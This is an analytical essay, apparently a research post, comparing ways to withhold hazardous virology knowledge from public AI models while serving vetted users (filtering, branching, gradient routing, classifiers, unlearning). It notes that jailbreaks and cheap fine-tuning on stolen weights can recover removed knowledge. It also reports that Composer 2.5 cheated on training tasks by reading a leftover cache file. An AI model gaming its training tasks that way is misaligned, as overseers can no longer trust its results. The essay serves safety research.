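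This measure resembles the compute ratio, and on that scale the token-filtered model would score about 0.00014. That score is not directly comparable with the 0.65 that Roland and colleagues found for a removed story topic, because Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with smaller, fully trained models rather than with earlier stages of one large run. They also removed a much bigger and more distinctive subject.

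The filtered models also did worse at answering medical questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, they scored close to guessing. On health questions that people commonly search for, the correctness of the token-filtered models' answers fell by a factor of ten or more. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, while one of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering, and scores in other sciences and the humanities did not change noticeably.

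### Why the gap grows with scale

The factor of 7,000 applies only to the largest model. For smaller ones it was lower, and Rathi and Radford trace the trend to the way loss falls as compute increases. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medicine follows one power law and the filtered model's loss follows a flatter one:

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

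C is training compute, and A and B are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute at which an unfiltered model would match a filtered one. The factor by which filtering wastes compute on the removed subject then grows as

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

The exponents differ because models learn different things at different sizes. A small model improves on medical text mainly by learning grammar, common words and the usual shape of an explanation, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its further improvement comes from medical content, which is missing from the filtered model's training data. Roland and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own models, in which the gap also widened between 50 million and 5 billion parameters.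 In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they removed viral proteins.

The filtered model loses little outside the removed subject, because the remaining text still covers everything else, and it may even improve. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They kept the number of training steps the same, so the filtered models used more of their compute on other articles. Those models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting text on culture, geography and history.

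If these trends continue, a duplicate run becomes more valuable with every generation, because the unfiltered model improves at virology at the normal rate while the filtered public model improves more slowly. On release day, the unfiltered model would also roughly match the public model in other subjects at no extra cost, because the same training recipe produces nearly the same general ability.

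### Whether the trend reaches the frontier

The evidence comes from models far below frontier size. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 16,000 times as much compute as those in *Deep Ignorance* and more than a million times as much as Rathi and Radford's largest. A power law that holds from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters could fail before frontier size.

Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the effect of filtering might be U-shaped, growing with scale at first and then shrinking. A sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped past the filter, or from a few documents it found with a search tool. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A bigger model trains on more text,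 so the filter has to miss a smaller fraction of it to give the same protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

A capable model might also work out the missing material from what it knows. O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities improve. One commenter replied that a model that knows plenty of chemistry and biology should be able to generalise to the dangerous parts, and that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart. O'Brien also finds it hard to reconcile the positive results from Anthropic and his own team with negative ones from OpenAI.

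If they are right, the case for a duplicate run weakens along with the case for filtering. The second model is valuable only to the extent that the first lacks something. If the filtered model could reconstruct the withheld virology, the unfiltered one would add little, and the filter would not be protecting the public either. In an intermediate case, the filtered model could reconstruct it, but only with long reasoning and many searches. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help then, because the visible reasoning gives a monitoring system more to catch. For a vetted user, the unfiltered model would mainly save time.

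The stand-ins also differ from the material a developer would want to withhold. WMDP tests facts that are related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves, and knowing them is far from enough to make a weapon. Medicine is a very large field with its own vocabulary, so removing it takes away a lot of knowledge. The material a developer would withhold is a much smaller part of biology and chemistry, and it shares most of its vocabulary with harmless work. I expect filtering it would produce a gap much smaller than 7,000-fold, though nobody has measured it.

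The gap between the two models outside the filtered subject may not stay negligible either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters meant to improve data quality, reports that language models can do best with no filter. Hazard filters remove different text, and usually less of it, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large model gets nothing useful from the documents a filter discards.

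### The loss of neighbouring science

Filtering is more likely to weaken a model on subjects close to the filtered one. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science separately from loss on culture and history. Removing only the biology articles made the model somewhat worse at the related sciences, even though their articles were still in the training data. A stricter filter that also removed the related articles made the model even worse at those sciences, but it removed more biology too, because some of those articles contained biology.

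That trade-off underlies a serious objection to hazard filtering. To make a capable model unhelpful with biological weapons, a developer might have to remove a lot of ordinary microbiology and chemistry, since the model could otherwise use it to work out what was filtered. The public model would be much less useful to students, doctors and drug companies, and the protection might still fail as models get better at doing their own research. On this view, it is better to train on everything and guard the finished model with classifiers, which the developer can update whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

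Finer filters partly answer this objection. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* was deliberately crude, and Shilov and colleagues report that the paper's classifier has 44% precision when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A laxer setting of the same classifier removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2% in the final one, though it must also have let more hazardous text through. In its post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI predicts that better filters will be even more effective while removing far less.

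Filtering by token works better than filtering by document because it can cut a dangerous paragraph and keep the rest of a textbook. When Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, the token filter consistently preserved more biology than the document filter for the same loss of medicine. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter well if the developer sets it to remove too much and the model is large enough to learn the neighbouring subjects from what remains. But the more aggressive settings made their models worse in all areas.

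A frontier developer would easily have enough compute for a better classifier. If it devoted 0.83% of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run to filtering, the same share as O'Brien and colleagues, it could use roughly 200 times as much compute per token as they did. But compute may not be the main difficulty. Chen and colleagues tried a much larger second classifier and it did not help, perhaps because harm is too nuanced to define well in a prompt.

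Even a perfect classifier wouldn't help when the same text, such as an explanation of how a virus enters human cells, is useful for both legitimate and hazardous work. The developer has to decide whether to train the public model on it. Removing it makes the model worse at legitimate biology, but including it could help a capable model work out the hazardous information that was filtered out.

The filter's precision also determines who would want the unfiltered specialist model. With a precise filter, the public model would be good enough for most biologists, and perhaps only a thousand people who work on dangerous pathogens would need the specialist model, making it very expensive per user. With a crude filter, many ordinary biologists and chemists would need it too. That would spread the cost over more users, but the developer would have to vet far more people, any of whom could misuse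 the model or lose control of an account.

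## Cheaper ways to give vetted users the withheld knowledge

Since a duplicate run repeats nearly all of the first one, a specialist model ought to be possible for far less. A developer has four main substitutes to consider:

- It can train a copy of the filtered model further on the withheld text.
- It can design one run so that the hazardous knowledge collects in parts of the network that it can delete.
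- It can train one unfiltered model and put two sets of safeguards around it.
- It can give the filtered model the relevant documents whenever a vetted user needs them.

### Branching from a filtered base

To branch, a developer pretrains one base model on filtered data and copies it. The original becomes the public model, while the copy trains a little longer, on the withheld text, to become the specialist model. OpenAI did something similar commercially with GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model built on a general one.

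The cost follows from the rule that pretraining compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose a full run processes D tokens and costs C, and the withheld text makes up a share d of the data. The developer replaces the withheld text with other harmless text, so the filtered run also costs C. The copy then has to process the withheld text, which is d × D tokens. A model that trains on nothing but virology for a while tends to get worse at everything else, so the developer mixes in r ordinary tokens for every withheld one, a practice called rehearsal. The copy therefore processes d × D × (1 + r) extra tokens, and the bill for both models is

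C × (1 + d(1 + r))

With d = 1% and r = 4, this comes to 1.05C, against 2C for a duplicate run. If C is $800 million, the branch adds about $40 million.

The saving shrinks as the filter removes more:

| Withheld share of the data | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.002C | 1.005C | 1.01C |
| 1% | 1.02C | 1.05C | 1.10C |
| 8.4% | 1.17C | 1.42C | 1.84C |

The last row uses the share of documents that the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed in the main training phase. With r = 4, branching costs as much as a duplicate run once the withheld share reaches 20%. A developer might also want to train the copy on the withheld text several times. Three passes at d = 1% and r = 4 would bring the total to 1.15C.

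The formula covers pretraining only, not post-training or serving.

### How well branched models perform

Roland and colleagues compared branching with separately filtered models at 800 million parameters. Their ordinary data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. For filtering, they trained five models from scratch, one with none of these subjects and four with one subject each. For branching, they trained one base model on the ordinary data alone, then a separate copy of it on each subject with r = 4.

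The branched models did about as well as the separately trained ones. Their compute ratios were similar on ordinary text, on the subject each model was supposed to cover, and on the subjects it was not.

Roland and colleagues did this with less compute than the formula allows. They limited the total for all the branched models to the compute of one ordinary run, so the compute for the branches came out of the base model's training. The four branches needed 5% of the total by the formula, leaving about 95% for the base model. A developer that finished the base model first and then used additional compute for the branch should do at least as well.

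Their smaller experiment, with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories, shows what happens when the branches take a bigger share. The numbers are compute ratios, where 1 means equal to a model trained on everything:

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topic the model should know | Topics it should not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Branching, all weights trained | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
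| Branching, small adapters trained | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Four of the 48 topics were withheld. If all topics were equally common, those four made up a twelfth of the data, and with r = 2 the branches used a quarter of the total compute. The base model stopped training early to leave compute for the branches, which probably explains most of the drop to 0.87 on ordinary stories. The fully trained branches did slightly better on the topic they were meant to know than the model that had trained on everything from the start.

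The adapters in the last row are small sets of extra weights. The developer freezes the base model and trains only the adapter on the withheld text, using a technique called LoRA. One copy of the base model can then serve everyone, with the adapter switched on for vetted users, which avoids most of the cost of serving a separate specialist model. But adapters may be too small to hold a large body of knowledge. Roland and colleagues note that their own setting favoured adapters, because it had little withheld text and the training made a single pass through it. Their adapters also interfered with each other, and the model did worse in every category with all four switched on than with the virology adapter alone. A developer whose users need both biology and cybersecurity would do better to train one adapter on both.

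The scaling runs, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, tested only the adapter version of branching, and only for virology. The adapter version's results were close to those of the separately filtered model at every size. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also use about 170,000 times as much compute as their largest run.

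Teaching a subject late may have drawbacks. Shilov and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which suggest that a model learns less from the same material after pretraining than during it. Roland and colleagues cite other work in which late training on a new subject damaged older abilities, though they saw little sign of this themselves. But a branched model learned chemistry and statistics without virology, so it may be weak at combining them with virology, and the compute ratio could miss this. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large model.

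### What it cost to restore viral proteins

In a study led by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of restoring filtered knowledge to protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They trained models of several sizes without viral proteins, then trained them further on those proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the further training took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $47 to $79 at $4 per H100-hour.

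By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so restoring the lost performance took only 0.25–0.42% of C. The strictest filter had removed 4.8% of the database entries, so the branching formula would give a compute estimate of 4.8% of C even with no ordinary proteins mixed in. That is more than ten times too high, because the formula assumes that the copy trains on all the withheld data, and these models caught up long before that.

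Maiwald and colleagues did the further training on viral proteins alone, which made their 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at predicting other proteins. The increase in loss was less than a tenth of the gap that the training closed. Rehearsal is meant to prevent this kind of damage, so a developer would probably want to include some.

Restoring withheld knowledge may cost more for a language model. A protein model does one narrow job, which the tests in this study measured almost directly. A vetted virologist wants a model that can explain a result, criticise an experimental plan and write analysis code, and predicting virology text well is only a first step towards that. Protein sequences are also available in tidy public databases, and the $80 excludes the cost of finding and preparing data. A developer already has the text its filter removed, although some of it will be harmless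 material caught by mistake.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the necessary share of pretraining grew with model size, from 0.10–0.16% of C at 150 million parameters to 0.33–0.37% at 650 million. The range at 3 billion is too wide to show whether the growth continued. If a frontier model needed 0.4%, the cost would be about $3 million, and if it needed the full 5% from the formula, the cost would be $40 million, both small additions to an $800 million run.

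Small language models seem to behave similarly. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring what the filter removed from a 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in compute, given a suitable dataset. A cost that low would favor branching but weaken filtering as a protection against theft, because anyone else with the public model's weights and the right data could also restore the knowledge cheaply.

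### One run that produces both models

A developer can also train a single model on all the data while controlling which parts of the network learn from the hazardous text. The developer then keeps those parts for vetted users and deletes them for everyone else.

Roland and colleagues call their version GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add a small extra block to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology blocks always learn from it, but the rest of the network does so only about half the time. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's performance was close to that of models trained separately on filtered data, whether on ordinary text, retained subjects or removed subjects. Turning on several modules at once did not make the model worse, so a developer could give one user virology, another cybersecurity and a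 third both.

The headline fivefold saving comes from comparing one GRAM run, which costs C, with five separately filtered runs. For one public model and one specialist model, the saving falls to twofold. Branching costs 1.05C, so GRAM saves only about 5% of a run by comparison.

GRAM's other advantages may matter more than that 5%. The public and specialist models share one set of weights, so the specialist model does not need its own chips, which could cost tens of millions of dollars a year. GRAM also works better when the filter misses hazardous text. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and adapter branching both treated the unlabelled text as ordinary, and their public models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the withheld subjects. With GRAM the ratio was 0.60, probably because the virology blocks,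 once specialised, absorb most of what the model learns from virology text, labelled or not.

Shilov and colleagues developed a related method, selective gradient masking, and tested how well the specialist model performs before deleting anything. They reserved a small part of a 254-million-parameter network for biology, and biology articles could update only that part. With their default settings, the specialist model was no better at biology than an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so it would be of little use to a biologist.

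They then enlarged the reserved part and let biology articles update some of the shared weights too. This cut the compute penalty on biology from 85% to 30% and barely changed performance on other subjects. After these changes, the public version was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, while a filtered model was as good as one trained with 5%.

| | Specialist model on biology | Public model on biology |
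|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, default settings | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Gradient masking, relaxed settings | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Filtering, with a separate unfiltered run | 1.00 | 0.05 |

So the developer has to choose between a specialist model and a public model that knows less. If the 30% penalty persisted at frontier scale, the developer could make up for it by spending about 1.43C (C/0.7) on the run, but branching would be cheaper.

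GRAM has a similar trade-off. In the children's stories experiment, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared network learned from the withheld topics. When it always learned from them instead of never, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topic the model should know, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics it should not know.

Masking can limit the effect of large-scale labelling mistakes. In a test where Spanish stood in for the hazardous subject, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled in the training data. The public model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

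A third method, described in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), uses a secret key to give a single network extra abilities. The network behaves like a public model until the key rearranges about 5% of its weights. Training it this way added about 5% to the pretraining compute, not counting the further training that puts in the private material. In one test, a 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 invented biographies and could recite all of them with the key and none without it.

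This is a clever way to publish a model's weights while keeping some of its abilities private, but it seems risky for dangerous knowledge. Everyone would have the hazardous material, protected only by a key that the developer could never change. El Feghali and colleagues tried several ways to access the biographies without the full key, and all failed, but they offer no mathematical proof of security. They also tested only harmless stand-ins: other languages, instruction following, and the biographies.

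For a developer with a valuable flagship model, branching has a practical advantage over all of these methods because the developer can train the public model in the ordinary way and decide about the specialist model afterwards. GRAM, masking and keyed weights all change the main run, so a mistake could damage the public model as well. Software details can matter a lot. At 200 million parameters, correcting how GRAM combined updates from small batches of text raised its compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

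### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two versions of one model, so there is no second model to build. Training costs C, and the specialist version automatically matches the other in capability. If Anthropic filters any hazardous text out before training, neither version is trained on it.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and that they hand risky requests to an older, weaker model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, again share the same underlying model.

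When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Particular groups could still be interrupted much more often. If biologists and security workers accounted for 3% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions while the average stayed under 5%.

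Filtering could reduce this inconvenience. A public model with little knowledge of how to enhance viruses needs fewer safeguards around virology in general, so the developer could let it answer more harmless questions instead of passing them to an older model. Whether users would be better off depends on how much ordinary biology the filter removed along with the dangerous material.

The drawback of the Fable arrangement is that every server running the public product holds weights that contain the withheld knowledge. With branching, the developer can keep the specialist weights on a few well-guarded machines.

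The two arrangements differ by about 5% in pretraining compute, so a developer that prefers the Fable arrangement probably has better reasons than saving on pretraining, such as avoiding the damage that filtering does to neighbouring science, post-training only one model, and updating the safeguards quickly. These reasons are strong if the classifiers are good, but weaker if the developer expects to lose its weights or expects determined users to keep finding ways past the classifiers.

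A developer can also use both, giving vetted users the branched model and the public the filtered model with classifiers around it. The classifiers would catch some requests that depend on material that the filter missed or that users supply.

### Supplying the documents

The option with the lowest upfront cost is to train nothing extra. The developer keeps the withheld text in a searchable library, and when a vetted user asks a question, a search tool finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use withheld information well when it is supplied this way.

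Suppose a virologist loads 50 papers of 10,000 tokens each, and the model accepts that much text at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a list price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, so those 500,000 tokens would cost about $5. Follow-up questions cost less because Anthropic charges a lower rate for text the model has already processed, a rate it cut by 75% with Fable 5.1.

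With 10,000 vetted users, a duplicate run costs $80,000 per user, which would pay for 16,000 readings of the virologist's 50 papers. Most researchers would never need that many. But a security team whose software agents read 500,000 new tokens a hundred times a day would spend about $180,000 a year, and a trained specialist model could be cheaper for that team if it needed less reading. An unfiltered model needs documents too, so the added cost of this option is only the reading beyond what that model would need.

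The library also has advantages for security and updating. No model's weights contain the withheld knowledge, so there is no specialist model to steal, and the developer can record which documents each user opens. The developer can add a new paper the day it appears, whereas a trained model would need more training to learn it. Cutting off a user's account is immediate and equally easy with either approach.

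Documents help less when it is unclear which ones to search for. One per cent of a 42-trillion-token dataset is 420 billion tokens, and the search tool has to pick out a few hundred thousand of them. A model that has never trained on virology may search for the wrong papers, or fail to detect that one of them contradicts the rest of the field.

Members of the public can use the same method. Much of the text a developer would withhold comes from the open web, and anyone who finds it can paste it into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models made with gradient masking to have the same weakness, and they recommend removing knowledge only as one of several layers of protection. The developer would still need classifiers on the public model, and would have to relax them for vetted users so that the model doesn't refuse to discuss the documents they supply.

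Documents and branching work well together. A short branch could teach the model the vocabulary and main ideas of a field, and the library could provide the details. That might let the developer leave the most dangerous specifics out of the weights.

### Why adding knowledge works better than removing it

A developer could also try branching in reverse, by training one model on everything, giving that model to vetted users, and then using unlearning to erase the hazardous subjects from a copy for the public. This would cost only slightly more than C. The vetted users would get the original, undamaged model, which is better for them than a branch.

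The problem is the public copy, because further training can restore most of the knowledge it unlearned. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. In the children's stories experiment, MaxEnt lowered the compute ratio on removed topics to only 0.84, and brief further training on those topics raised it to 0.98. The filtered models went from 0.78 to 0.87 after the same training. At 800 million parameters, further training again reversed most of the unlearning.

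Shilov and colleagues found a similar contrast with another unlearning method, RMU. After RMU, their model needed 13 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, while a model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million.

Unlearning methods mostly change how a model uses its knowledge and leave much of that knowledge in the weights. Pretraining spreads knowledge about viruses across many parameters that also store ordinary biology, so it is hard to find and erase all of it without damaging the rest. Adding a subject is easier because the developer doesn't need to know where anything is stored and only has to keep training until the model is good enough.

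It is also much easier to check that a model has certain knowledge than that it lacks it. A branched model has worked if it can answer virologists' questions, but when an unlearned model fails to answer them, either the knowledge is gone or nobody has found the right prompt yet. If unlearning fails, hazardous knowledge remains in a model that is open to everyone, whereas a failed branch affects only a few thousand vetted users, who get a disappointing specialist model.

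Further training is less of a risk if the public can use the model only through the developer's website or software, because users can't freely retrain the weights there. But Shilov and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks and reworded questions also brought back supposedly erased knowledge. And restricting access offers no protection if someone steals the weights.

### Choosing between the routes

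For a developer that has already decided to filter, branching seems the best substitute for a duplicate run. It costs about half as much in total, and the specialist models it produced in small experiments were about as good. A full duplicate would be justified only if a frontier model needs to learn hazardous subjects alongside everything else to use them well, and there is not much evidence for that yet. A developer that trusts its classifiers and its security can skip filtering and get a perfect specialist model for C.

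The table assumes that the withheld text is 1% of the data and that the developer mixes in four ordinary tokens for each withheld one. It leaves out post-training and serving.

| Route | Compute for both models | Specialist model in the withheld subject | What the public model still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate run | 2C | Full parity | What the filter missed or the model can infer |
| Branching | 1.05C | About equal to a separately trained model at 800 million parameters, and up to 5 billion with adapters | Same as for a duplicate run |
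| GRAM | C | Close to parity in small models | About the same as a filtered model, or less if the labels are poor |
| Gradient masking, relaxed settings | C | Compute ratio of about 0.70 | Somewhat more than a filtered model (0.12 against 0.05) |
| One model, two sets of safeguards | C | Full parity | Everything, behind classifiers |
| Filtered model with documents | C, plus about $5 per 500,000 tokens read | Good when the documents contain the answer, untested on long research projects | Same as for a duplicate run, plus whatever users paste in |
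| Unlearning for the public copy | Slightly over C | Full parity | Much of the subject, in a form that further training can recover |

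## How separate post-training makes the models differ

Branching and duplicate runs both produce two base models that are nearly the same outside the withheld subject. Each model then needs its own post-training, which can make the two differ even in subjects that were not filtered. It also adds a cost not included in the pretraining figures.

### What the developer can reuse

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Both models can learn from the same examples, but each has to be trained separately, because instruction tuning changes the weights and the two models start from different ones. This training is cheap, and it probably adds little difference between the models, since both learn to imitate the same answers.

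Reinforcement learning separates the models more, because each generates its own training data. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose only one method solves a statistics problem well. The unfiltered model tries it in 5% of attempts, because its training data included many virology papers that use it, and the filtered model tries it in 1%. If each makes 16 attempts, the unfiltered model has a 56% chance of trying the method at least once, and the filtered model has a 15% chance. The algorithm can reinforce only what a model has tried, so the unfiltered model is much more likely to learn the method. After thousands of such problems, the two models could approach problems quite differently.

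Small differences between base models seem to persist through post-training. Rush found in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a coding model's pretraining loss improved its results after reinforcement learning. Cursor, the AI coding tool company that makes the Composer models, also selects and creates harder tasks during the run as the model improves, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Two models that improve at different speeds would then train on different tasks, which would make them differ more.

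The tasks are reusable and may be the most valuable part. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's post-training gains to better synthetic data and practice environments, with no new algorithms. The experiments behind the recipe are also reusable, as they are in pretraining. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took more than 91% of the compute at every post-training stage. A second model with the same recipe would repeat only the final runs, which took less than 9%.

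Supervision is harder to reuse. Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat on its tasks during training. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, it once recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. A second model might find different tricks, so someone has to monitor its training too.

In safety training, the developer teaches the model which requests to refuse. Both models can train on the same examples about fraud or self-harm, but not on the same examples about viruses, because the specialist model should help with many virus-related requests that the public model should decline.

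| Stage | What the developer can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Example requests and answers, training settings | The training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, practice environments, graders, code | Every attempt and weight update, the choice of task difficulty, checks for cheating |
| Safety training | Examples outside the withheld subject, known jailbreaks | The training run, examples inside the withheld subject, the tests |

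### What reinforcement learning costs

Published figures for the share of compute that goes to post-training vary widely. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues report that turning it into a reasoning model took another 96,561, or 8% of that model's total, while the instruction-following version took 7,128, or 0.6%. Including experiments, reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours spent on the Olmo 3 family, not counting those used to generate training data.

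At the other extreme, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training the model used more compute than pretraining its base model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, though that figure seems to include some further pretraining. Cursor is unusual because it built Composer 2.5 on a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it didn't have to pay for the original pretraining run.

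A frontier developer's share is probably between Olmo's and Cursor's, but no figure for a 2026 flagship seems to be public. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives one reason to expect the share to rise with budgets. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. That model is tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models.

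Each FLOP of reinforcement learning also costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. Pretraining chips process many tokens of existing text at once, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempts one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Attempts by the Olmo reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Writing them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, so the chips assigned to training sat idle about 75% of the time.

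Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their study and 1–10% in its appendix, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Measurements from *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller Italian model, are consistent with a low figure. Post-training took about 1.6% of the GPU-hours but did 0.6% of the arithmetic, so each FLOP took roughly two and a half times the average GPU time.

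The table applies the earlier cost formula to a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour, with 35% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning. Branching adds 5% to pretraining, as before. When there are two base models, each gets its own reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining FLOP | Cost per model | Duplicate run, both models | Branching, both models | One model, two sets of safeguards |
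|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.6 billion | $0.84 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | $0.28 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 100% | $2.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $6.5 billion | $3.6 billion |

Branching saves nearly half the cost of a duplicate run when there is no reinforcement learning, but only about a tenth when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. In that case, having two base models is expensive with or without branching. This is a strong argument for one model with two sets of safeguards, unless the developer can avoid repeating most of the reinforcement learning.

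A developer might be able to use its finished public model to teach the specialist one through on-policy distillation. In this technique, the student model generates its own answers, the teacher model supplies its probabilities for each possible next token, and the student's probabilities are adjusted towards the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then using on-policy distillation in place of the previous pipeline's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. The same technique could also carry later upgrades across to the developer's specialist model.

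*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that a distillation update costs about as much as a reinforcement learning update. Any saving from distillation would therefore have to come from needing fewer updates or shorter answers. Such a saving seems likely, because the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score for a very long attempt.

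### Telling drift from chance

Two models trained on the same data with the same recipe would still differ somewhat, because each starts from random weights and trains on the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. The developer needs to know how much difference a new seed makes before it attributes a gap between the models to filtering or post-training.

Random variation between pretraining runs has a small effect on average scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced almost as much variation as changing both. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard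 tests. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the general average by half a point, which is no more than the spread between those three runs.

Scores on a single test vary more between runs than averages across tests do. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter run on three different sets of data. The overall averages stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, but scores on a common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Full reruns would probably vary more. Occasionally a run goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable "with some exceptions".

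Post-training can be much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions. If that means roughly ±7 points for one run, two models from the same recipe could differ by almost 10 points by chance. A frontier developer's runs may be steadier than those in this small project, but the result shows that a single comparison can prove little.

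Testing also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the same finished models with different seeds and found that each model's scores on small mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. One of those tests has 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by more than three points.

A developer can average out testing noise by repeating each test many times, but averaging out training noise requires more training runs, and nobody will pretrain a flagship five times to measure its variance. A practical substitute is to train several small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models with different seeds, give them all the same post-training, and check whether a gap consistently appears in the same direction. If the specialist flagship then scores three points lower on coding than the public one, the developer can compare that gap with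 those between the small pairs. A virologist using the specialist model gets weaker help with code whatever the cause, but the cause affects how the developer would fix it. The developer might rerun a training stage if the gap came from chance, but would need to change the recipe if the gap were consistent.

### Why the data should flow one way

The developer can safely train the specialist model on most of the public model's outputs, because the public model was not meant to have any knowledge that the specialist should lack. Its solutions to coding and mathematics problems are good training material. However, the developer needs to remove the public model's refusals in the withheld subject, or the specialist may learn to refuse requests from virologists.

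Training the public model on the specialist's outputs could undo the filtering. The specialist's answers may contain the facts that the developer withheld, and the developer's hazard filter would miss some of them. A model can also pass on traits through text that does not mention them.

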